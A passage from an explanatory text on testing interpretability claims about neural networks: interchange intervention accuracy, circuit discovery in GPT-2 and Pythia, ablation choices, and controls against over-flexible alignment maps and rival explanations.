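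IIA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[network's answer after swap *i* = algorithm's answer after swap *i*]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

This search is itself a fit, since it chooses parameters to reproduce data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the full matrix of directions contains about 16.8 million parameters. Unlike training a probe, the search fits the outcomes of interventions, so a good score is relevant to causal claims. But the score also depends on how flexible the mapping is, and an unrestricted mapping can match algorithms that the network doesn't use.

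Huang and colleagues ran the search on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best places for *L* were in layers 8 to 10, and the best places for *U* were in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price. We would expect this order if the network checks the lower bound first and sometimes stops there.

### Four algorithms that give the same answers

The price-range task has several correct solutions, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) compared four of them in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that answered 85% of the questions correctly. They searched many layers and positions for each algorithm and recorded the highest IIA. They also measured IIA with random directions in place of learned ones.

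| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the query is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Random directions already score about 0.60, because many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so a score of 0.72 is only a small improvement. The two algorithms that check a bound improve on their random baselines by 0.36 or more, while the other two improve by about 0.1. The two bound-checking algorithms are also compatible with each other, since the first leaves the upper-bound check inside its final step.

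All four algorithms answer every question correctly, but Alpaca doesn't, which limits how high IIA can go. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. The best IIA for the two-check algorithm was still 0.71, in much the same layers and positions, so Alpaca seems to go through similar steps even when its answer is wrong. The directions learned for the lower-bound check also worked with new bounds. Their IIA was 0.94 with the bounds used to learn them, 5.49 and 8.49, and 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51.

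A high IIA is stronger evidence for a proposed algorithm than a low IIA is against it. According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score may only mean that the network stores the variable in a way the search can't find, or that nobody thought of the right algorithm. Sun and Toneva are more cautious about high scores. They regard a match with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements it.

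In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT, an older language model from Google, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, and the search found directions for it with an IIA of 100%. A second search within those directions found smaller sets that held the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had apparently stored the identities of both words in the original directions, so copying them also copied the relation between the words. The perfect score therefore supports a claim about how this part of the network affects the answer, but not the claim that the network has already worked out the relation at this layer.

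The same check gave a different result in a network trained to compare pairs of objects. Directions for "the first pair matches" had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 99%, but searching them for the identity of the first object did no better than chance, so this network does seem to store the relation itself.

### Starting from the circuit

The best-known example of the bottom-up approach is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output to find its circuit for the name-completion task. In one of their sentences, Mary and John visit a store and John hands a drink to someone, so the network should predict "Mary".

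Their main tool was path patching, a narrower form of interchange intervention that replaces what one head sends along a chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. They took the replacement activations from a run of the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. When they patched only the direct route from each head to the output, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the correct name's lead over the other name, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

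The three helpful heads attend mostly to the correct name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues then repeated the backward search from these copying heads and found heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. Further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

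Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for such a circuit:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole network.
- *Completeness*: it contains every component that the network uses for the task.
- *Minimality*: it contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

Completeness is the hardest to establish, because a faithful circuit can leave out parts that matter only when something else fails. For example, a circuit for GPT-2 small could be perfectly faithful without the backup heads, which start copying the correct name to the output once the usual copying heads are removed. A researcher can expose the omission by removing the usual copying heads from both the circuit and the whole network. After that, only the network can still produce the name. The backup heads would also look irrelevant in a minimality test that removed one component at a time from an otherwise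 intact circuit.

The 26-head circuit did much better on these tests than a simpler faithful circuit, but it failed the most demanding ones. It also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together left the network unable to do the task.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. In the experiments described earlier, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 26 heads does more damage than replacing all 144, so the rest of the network also affects the result. Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies in which GPT-2 medium used the same circuit as GPT-2 small, while the Pythia family of language models used a different one. Since different models can use different circuits for the same task, "the circuit for this task" is too broad a description.

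### The replacement value

As the massive activations showed, an ablation result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a head outputs *h* = 11 when the correct name comes first in the sentence and *h* = 9 when it comes second, and later layers give the first name a lead of 3(*h* − 10) over the second. The table shows the correct name's lead:

| Replacement for *h* | Correct name is first | Correct name is second | Average |
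|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero | −30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a prompt with the opposite order | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Replacing the head's output with zero lowers the lead by the same amount, on average, as replacing it with its mean, but for a different reason. Replacing it with the mean removes the information about word order. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant 10 that the later layers rely on, so they strongly favour the second name whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and suspected this kind of cause.

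Resampled ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, so the replacement is always a value the component actually takes. In the example, using a prompt with the opposite order makes the head appear twice as important, because the replacement removes the right information and also supplies wrong information. A randomly chosen prompt would have this effect half the time and no effect the other half, so the lead would average 0.

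An average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Every sentence in the name-completion task repeats a name, so a head that signals "some name appears twice" would send nearly the same signal each time. Replacing its output with an average over those sentences would preserve the signal, and the head would look useless. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each sentence pattern, so that the replacement kept the grammatical information.

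### The outcome measure and the prompts

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the other name on 99.3% of the sentences, with an average lead of 3.56. But the average probability of the correct name was 49%, because the network also assigned probability to other words. An ablation that makes "the" more likely can lower the probability of "Mary" without changing its lead over the other name. A researcher who measures probability may then mistake a head for part of the name-choosing circuit.

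Researchers often turn the lead into a faithfulness score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the lead of the correct answer, and "nothing" means that every component has its activation from a contrasting prompt. If the leads are 3.2 for the circuit, 3.5 for the network and 0.5 for nothing, the score is 2.7/3 = 0.9. It is not a percentage, despite appearances. A circuit with a lead of 4.1 scores 1.2, and one that does worse than nothing scores below 0.

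Even a high score doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. But when they ran the same discovery method on an equal mixture of prompts from the two tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The separate circuits had scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. Of the combined circuit's connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

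A circuit can also fail to carry over between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. This worked in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs. Of the seven pairs of name-completion variants in GPT-2 small, six worked in one direction only and one in neither. On the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But circuits for continuing a repeated sequence carried over in every pair, so some mechanisms are less sensitive to the prompts. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a separate circuit in each group.

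### When later components make up the loss

The backup heads in GPT-2 small make ablation results hard to interpret because the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present. Kadem and Zheng point out that a common way of testing explanations, by removing the supposedly important components and then the unimportant ones, assumes there is no such dependence.

Suppose A normally gives the correct name a lead of 4 and B contributes nothing. When the researcher ablates A, B reacts and supplies a lead of 3. The lead falls by only 1, and A looks unimportant. There are at least three ways to detect what has happened:

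1. Ablate A while holding B at its activation from the normal run. The lead now falls by 4 instead of 1, and the difference of 3 is the compensation. Path patching works in this way when it changes only the direct route from a head to the output.
2. Ablate A and B together. The lead falls by 4, although removing A alone costs 1 and removing B alone costs nothing. The interaction *J* from the previous section is 4 − 1 − 0 = 3.
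3. Record B's activation before and after the ablation of A. This shows which component reacted, but it takes one of the other two experiments to show how much the reaction matters.

A network can recover from the removal of a component without having a backup for it. Transformers rescale activations at several points, so removing one large contribution can increase the influence of all the remaining ones. If many later components seem to gain influence by about the same factor, rescaling is a more likely explanation than a dedicated backup.

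If later components are free to react, the size of an ablation effect therefore measures how much the network as a whole needs A, which is what an engineer who plans to delete A needs to know. To explain the network's normal answer, a researcher needs to hold those components fixed, so that the effect measures how much A was contributing in the normal run.

### Activations that never occur together

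Copying an activation from a real run keeps the copied part within its normal range, but the combination may still be new. In the price-range task, for example, the base query might be 3, for which *L* is false, and the copied *U* might come from a query of 12, for which *U* is false. The resulting activation represents a price both below 5 and above 10, which no input with properly ordered bounds produces. The algorithm still predicts no, but a correct answer is weak evidence of how the network handles real prices, and an error may not count against the algorithm.

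Distributed alignment search can have the same problem with parts of an activation that the proposed algorithm doesn't mention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method divides an activation into a part for each variable and a leftover part that should have no effect on behaviour. A swap combines the variable's part from one run with the leftover part from another. If later layers respond to an unusual pairing of the two, the leftover part has more effect than the method assumes.

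Checking each number separately won't reveal such combinations. In the small network, *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 3 are both ordinary values, but the pair never occurs on an undisturbed run because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal there. To check the whole activation, the researcher can measure how far the altered activation is from its nearest neighbour among thousands of real ones, and compare that with the usual distance between real neighbours. Or she can train a classifier to tell altered activations from real ones, and see whether it beats guessing on new examples. Repeating both checks a few layers later is worthwhile, since a small oddity can grow. If some swaps look normal and others don't, reporting IIA separately for the two groups shows whether the result depends on the odd ones.

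When two components always move together, any experiment that separates them puts the network in a state it never enters by itself, but the result can still be informative. Setting *h*₁ to 0 while *h*₂ stayed at 3 showed that each component supplies half the output, and this result can be trusted because the output of that network is a plain sum in every state. In a trained network, a researcher can start with small separations and increase them gradually. An effect that grows smoothly probably reflects the component's ordinary role, while a sudden jump suggests that the intervention has triggered a response that plays no part in normal runs.

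## Checking that the mapping is not itself an empty fit

Distributed alignment search itself fits an alignment map, so a high IIA can reflect that map's flexibility more than the workings of the network. The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, a perfect match is no evidence of how the network works.

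### A map that supplies the answers

The theorem says that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs keep different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every output can be reached from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations would produce it.
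- The network is large enough to have a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption is the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy it with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

The price-range task shows why the theorem holds. The bounds are 5 and 10, and the algorithm's variable *U* records whether the price is below the upper bound. Suppose the map translates each activation into a code of two numbers, one for *U* and one for everything else, and that either number alone identifies the input. The codes for prices of 12 and 3 could then be (12, 12) and (3, 3).

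Copying *U* from the run on 3 into the run on 12 gives the code (3, 12). No ordinary run has this code, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The algorithm predicts yes for this swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer yes, so we define the map to return an unused one of these. We can do the same for every other mixed code. There are always enough unused activations because the codes are countable, while the activations that give a particular answer form a continuum.

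Every swap now has the predicted effect, even if the network never compares the price with the upper bound. The map works like a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. Even when the match is genuine, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is represented.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that training would find it from limited data or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. It also doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested some of those directly.

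### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues first experimented on a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which decides whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. They compared maps that pick out individual neurons, linear maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps built from a reversible neural network.

With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs was much harder to find in the trained network's third layer than in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. So where the network appeared to store the two comparisons depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

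The non-linear maps failed on one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Their IIA stayed around 50% on new examples. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never passed 55%, even on its training data. The map could memorise a small set of swaps but had too little capacity to memorise the full set.

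The second group of experiments used the name-completion task and Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm to all four. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before training.

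An untrained network can score 100% because every test includes a swap, which lets the map insert the answer. If the researcher doesn't swap any activations, the map has no effect and the network is as bad at the task as before.

During training, the 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight non-linear layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, so its score could not show whether the network had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. Since the type of map stayed the same while the network changed, this rise is evidence that simple maps measure something real about the network.

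Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may have supplied some of the answers.

Another test separated the trained and untrained networks much more clearly. In the main experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained networks therefore seem to have depended on names repeated from the training sentences.

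### A normally dormant pathway

A misleading match doesn't require a complicated map. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping the value along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Their example is a network with one input and three hidden numbers:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)  
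*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output always equals the input, and *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now take the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Replacing the base's value along **v** with the source's gives

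(1, 0, 1) + [(4, 0, 4)·**v**]**v** = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2×2 + 1 = 5 again. The difference in *h*₁ determines how far the swap moves the activation, and the resulting change in *h*₂ changes the output. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that **v** carries the input to the output, although *h*₃ does that in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names. They searched the MLP layer in block 8, which processes each position in the text separately, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each swap reduced the correct name's lead and how often the network then chose the other name. A reduction above 100% means the network preferred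 the other name on average.

| What was replaced | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

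The "disconnected part" is the part that cannot affect the output, like *h*₁. The MLP layer has at least 2,304 such dimensions, because the network compresses the layer's 3,072 numbers to 768 before using them. Removing the disconnected part made the MLP direction much less effective but made little difference in the residual stream. More tellingly, replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the lead, while replacing one direction within it cut the lead almost in half. Similarly, replacing both *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the three-number network gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

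Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicted which fact edits would work. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing weights. An edit could therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say that such swaps reveal facts about how the network works. They point out that a good direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-number network, removing that part from the direction of *h*₃, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

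The same calculation for **v** gives 2.6, so the misleading direction looks better than the good one. But both numbers depend on leaving the vectors shortened. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives 5 for both directions. The test can't single out *h*₃ in either case. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the three hidden numbers makes **v** play the role of *h*₃. They add that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

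Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The network gets 91.6% of the answers right, so they read an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything in the MLP layer. Measuring the reduction in the correct name's lead can make a weak effect look strong. For instance, lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components often contribute to one answer. They argue that if three components each removed half of the lead, together they would change the answer.

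The reply is strongest on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce the source's answer, which many directions could do, and that it would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups agree about where the name order is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree mainly about what a swap is supposed to show. A dormant pathway is a legitimate discovery about what the network can be made to do. But someone who claims that a component causes a behaviour usually means that it does so in ordinary runs, and for that claim the warning by Makelov and colleagues is justified. Replacing the whole component is an easy check. It can miss two contributions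 that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that cancelling pairs exist in as many MLP layers as their results would require.

### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared.

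Heap and colleagues then scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder by how well a language model could use them to tell which words activated each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and earlier researchers had found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

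A random network can score well because it still passes on information about which word it received. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in random networks they kept responding to one or a few. The autoencoders may have described both kinds of network correctly, but a high description score is not evidence of learned computation.

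Joshi and colleagues connect such results to a familiar statistical problem. Anyone who tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data will find some impressive patterns by chance. The same applies when researchers try dozens of layers and positions and report only the highest IIA.

### Comparisons to run alongside the test

These failures suggest five controls for a claim that a network implements an algorithm.

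1. Repeat the search on a random network. The random weights should have the same mean and spread as the trained ones, because Heap and colleagues found that copies made this way resembled the trained network more closely than its actual starting state did. If the original search kept the best result from 100 places, the control must do so too.

2. Repeat it with a scrambled algorithm. In the price-range task, the researcher could toss a coin once for each price and use the result in place of *U*. After a swap, the prediction would be yes if the base price is above the lower bound and the source price's coin came up heads. If the map does well on new pairs of the same prices, it is flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels, and its success with the real algorithm means little. A random network can't replace this control, since a trained network may be easier to match to many algorithms,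 including wrong ones.

3. Choose the type of map and the number of directions before seeing any results. Someone who keeps adding layers until IIA is high will often succeed, as the untrained Pythia models show.

4. Test on interventions that the search has not seen, and hold out whole categories of them. New sentences with familiar names were not enough to expose the untrained network, but new names were. In Alpaca, by contrast, directions learned with one pair of price bounds worked equally well with another.

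5. Report IIA for maps of increasing complexity, on both the trained and the random network. A large gap with simple maps is good evidence for the algorithm, while equal scores with complex maps are no evidence either way.

Two of these ideas come from an older debate about probes, in which researchers worried that a powerful classifier might learn the task itself. Some measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported accuracy against complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. The controls can show that a particular map is too flexible, but they can't determine which map is right.

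### Whether linear maps are a fair limit

Most researchers use only linear maps, partly because they are easy to train and invert. Linear maps also resemble the way a network reads its own activations. A layer usually begins by multiplying the activations by its weights, so it can read the value along a direction in one step. If a variable is stored in a more complicated way, the network needs further computation to extract it, and a non-linear map may be doing that computation instead of the network.

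Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task compares three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two does. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair and the first pair both match, does the same for the middle pair and the last pair, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and then whether the middle pair also matches. They trained one network to use the first algorithm by intervening on it during training and rewarding the answers that algorithm would give. At the second layer, linear maps gave an IIA of about 100% for the correct algorithm and 75% for the wrong one. For a network trained to use the second algorithm, the scores were about 100% and 65%. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly with both algorithms in both networks.

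This is a good argument for linear maps, though the experiment favoured them because its training forced each network to store the algorithm's variables in designated neurons, where a linear map can easily recover them. Ordinary training does not guarantee that variables will be stored this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but no known case of a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can still capture this arrangement, but it needs more than one direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts often behave like linear directions, but seldom perfectly.

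A linear map is therefore a reasonable default, though it can miss a variable that is stored non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also score highly by combining two unrelated directions in the network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. The direction that changes the output is active in ordinary runs, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier dispute.

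Their thought experiment adds a neuron to a normal language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose this neuron's value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second number determines the verb, where −1 gives "is" and 1 gives "are". The activations are then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman", and the model correctly outputs "is" for both. Swapping the value along the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes, from "woman" into "man", gives (0, 1), so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives (0, −3), so the model outputs "is". Both results match an absurd algorithm that gives "are" for women and "is" for men.

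The match fails if the researcher also swaps between two sentences about women. This swap changes nothing, so the network still outputs "is", but the absurd algorithm predicts "are". A test set with only pairs that differ in the proposed variable would miss this failure. *Parasite Features* also reports such spurious matches in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

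## Checking whether rival explanations pass the same tests

The controls just described can expose an alignment map that would fit almost any algorithm. Even with a suitably limited map, two different explanations may pass every test, and a researcher who looks for only one would not discover this. In a very small network, researchers can list all the candidate explanations and count how many pass.

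### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then searched for explanations in both usual orders.

Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND, and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. A gate fits if the activation always falls on the correct side of the cut-off. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete sets of fitting gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. These explanations only had to fit activations from undisturbed runs, not pass an intervention test.

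One search started from two algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. XOR has only four inputs, so a full test of one variable takes 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The search found 159 perfect mappings, excluding those already covered by other mappings, with at least one for each formula.

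As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

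The counts fell when a network was trained on several logic gates at once, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A network that uses the same few neurons for many tasks probably allows fewer alternative explanations. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

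### Which explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example when one is more detailed than the other. Méloux and colleagues therefore compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They call two explanations incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the algorithm is the same but located in different parts of the network.

This definition counts some interpretations as rivals even though they have a lot in common. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, the first neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the second computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. In the other half, the roles are reversed. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from using different cut-offs, above which an activation counts as 1. The first neuron computes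 NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and NOR with a cut-off of 0.321. For both to fit, its activation must be below −0.003 when both inputs are 1, between the cut-offs when one input is 1, and above 0.321 when neither is. The neuron therefore distinguishes all three possible numbers of 1s, and each label describes only part of this. The same is true of the second neuron.

Some of the other differences involve only combinations of values that can't occur. Two of the interpretations disagree only about whether a later neuron computes "not A" or "neither A nor B", where A and B are the outputs of the first two neurons. These gates give different results only when A is 0 and B is 1. If A is NAND and B is NOR, this can't happen, because A is 0 only when both of the network's inputs are 1, and B is 1 only when both are 0. Merging the interpretations that differ only on impossible combinations reduces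 the 24 to six.

Other rivals do conflict. If two explanations place the same step of the calculation in different neurons, an engineer who wants to change that step would make a different edit depending on which explanation they followed. The tests can still rule out many explanations. Only four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried on this second network had a perfect mapping.

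### Circuits that work on their own

Two circuits with no components in common may both be genuine. Suppose the small network with *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = *x* and *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is used only to determine whether *x* is positive. Either component alone is enough to give the right answer, but it would be false to say that the network uses only *h*₁, because *y* is the sum of both.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They used an optimiser to choose which connections to keep and set all the others to zero. After each search, they penalised the optimiser for choosing the same connections again. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, always gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in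 at least one of them. The common part kept shrinking as the number of circuits grew to 20. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections, and for each of the three, they could find another good circuit that left it out.

They conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their evidence that several mechanisms exist is stronger than their evidence that the network normally uses them. Setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the network in a very unusual state. With more than 32,000 connections to choose from, the optimiser may find routes that can do the task but contribute little in ordinary runs, like the dormant pathways discussed earlier. Removing the first circuit also leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46.2%, about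 what guessing between two names would give. Either the 96 shared connections matter or the other remaining connections interfere.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more limited but exhaustive test on pretrained language models from three families. For each question, it tests every subset of the neurons that a researcher would normally report as the circuit. Alternative circuits were common when the network's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

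### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Circuits can also look different because the search method had to choose among equivalent connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the network should continue with "D". They varied only how common the copied words and word fragments were in the network's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

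The circuits for rare words were larger, but much of the apparent specialisation by word frequency came from the search used to find the circuits. Repeated searches on the same frequency band selected different connections. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands, and activations were interchangeable between bands. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

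Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. For the frequency bands, the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026. The tests also didn't cover individual text positions or features within a component.

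Whether a circuit passes a test also depends on how researchers run it. Some keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In this study, doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can pass because of connections that aren't part of it.

Rai and colleagues ran similar transfer tests and often got the opposite result: circuits for one variant of a task failed on another. So when a group of prompts has its own circuit, they treat a separate mechanism as a hypothesis that the transfer test can support or undermine, since a difference in wiring alone is not enough to show a difference in mechanism.

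Sun and Toneva propose a way to check whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to say what it is. They make variants of each network by altering only components that don't matter for the task. In each round, they check for both networks whether its activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If *s* is the average number of times per round that the variant is closer, the score is

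1 − |*s* − 1|

When the variant is always closer, *s* is 2 and the score is 0, so the networks seem to use different algorithms. When it is closer half the time, *s* is 1 and the score is 1. Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each. Different algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 against each other on average, but only 0.01 against algorithms that count. On name completion, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

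### Circuits that many tasks share

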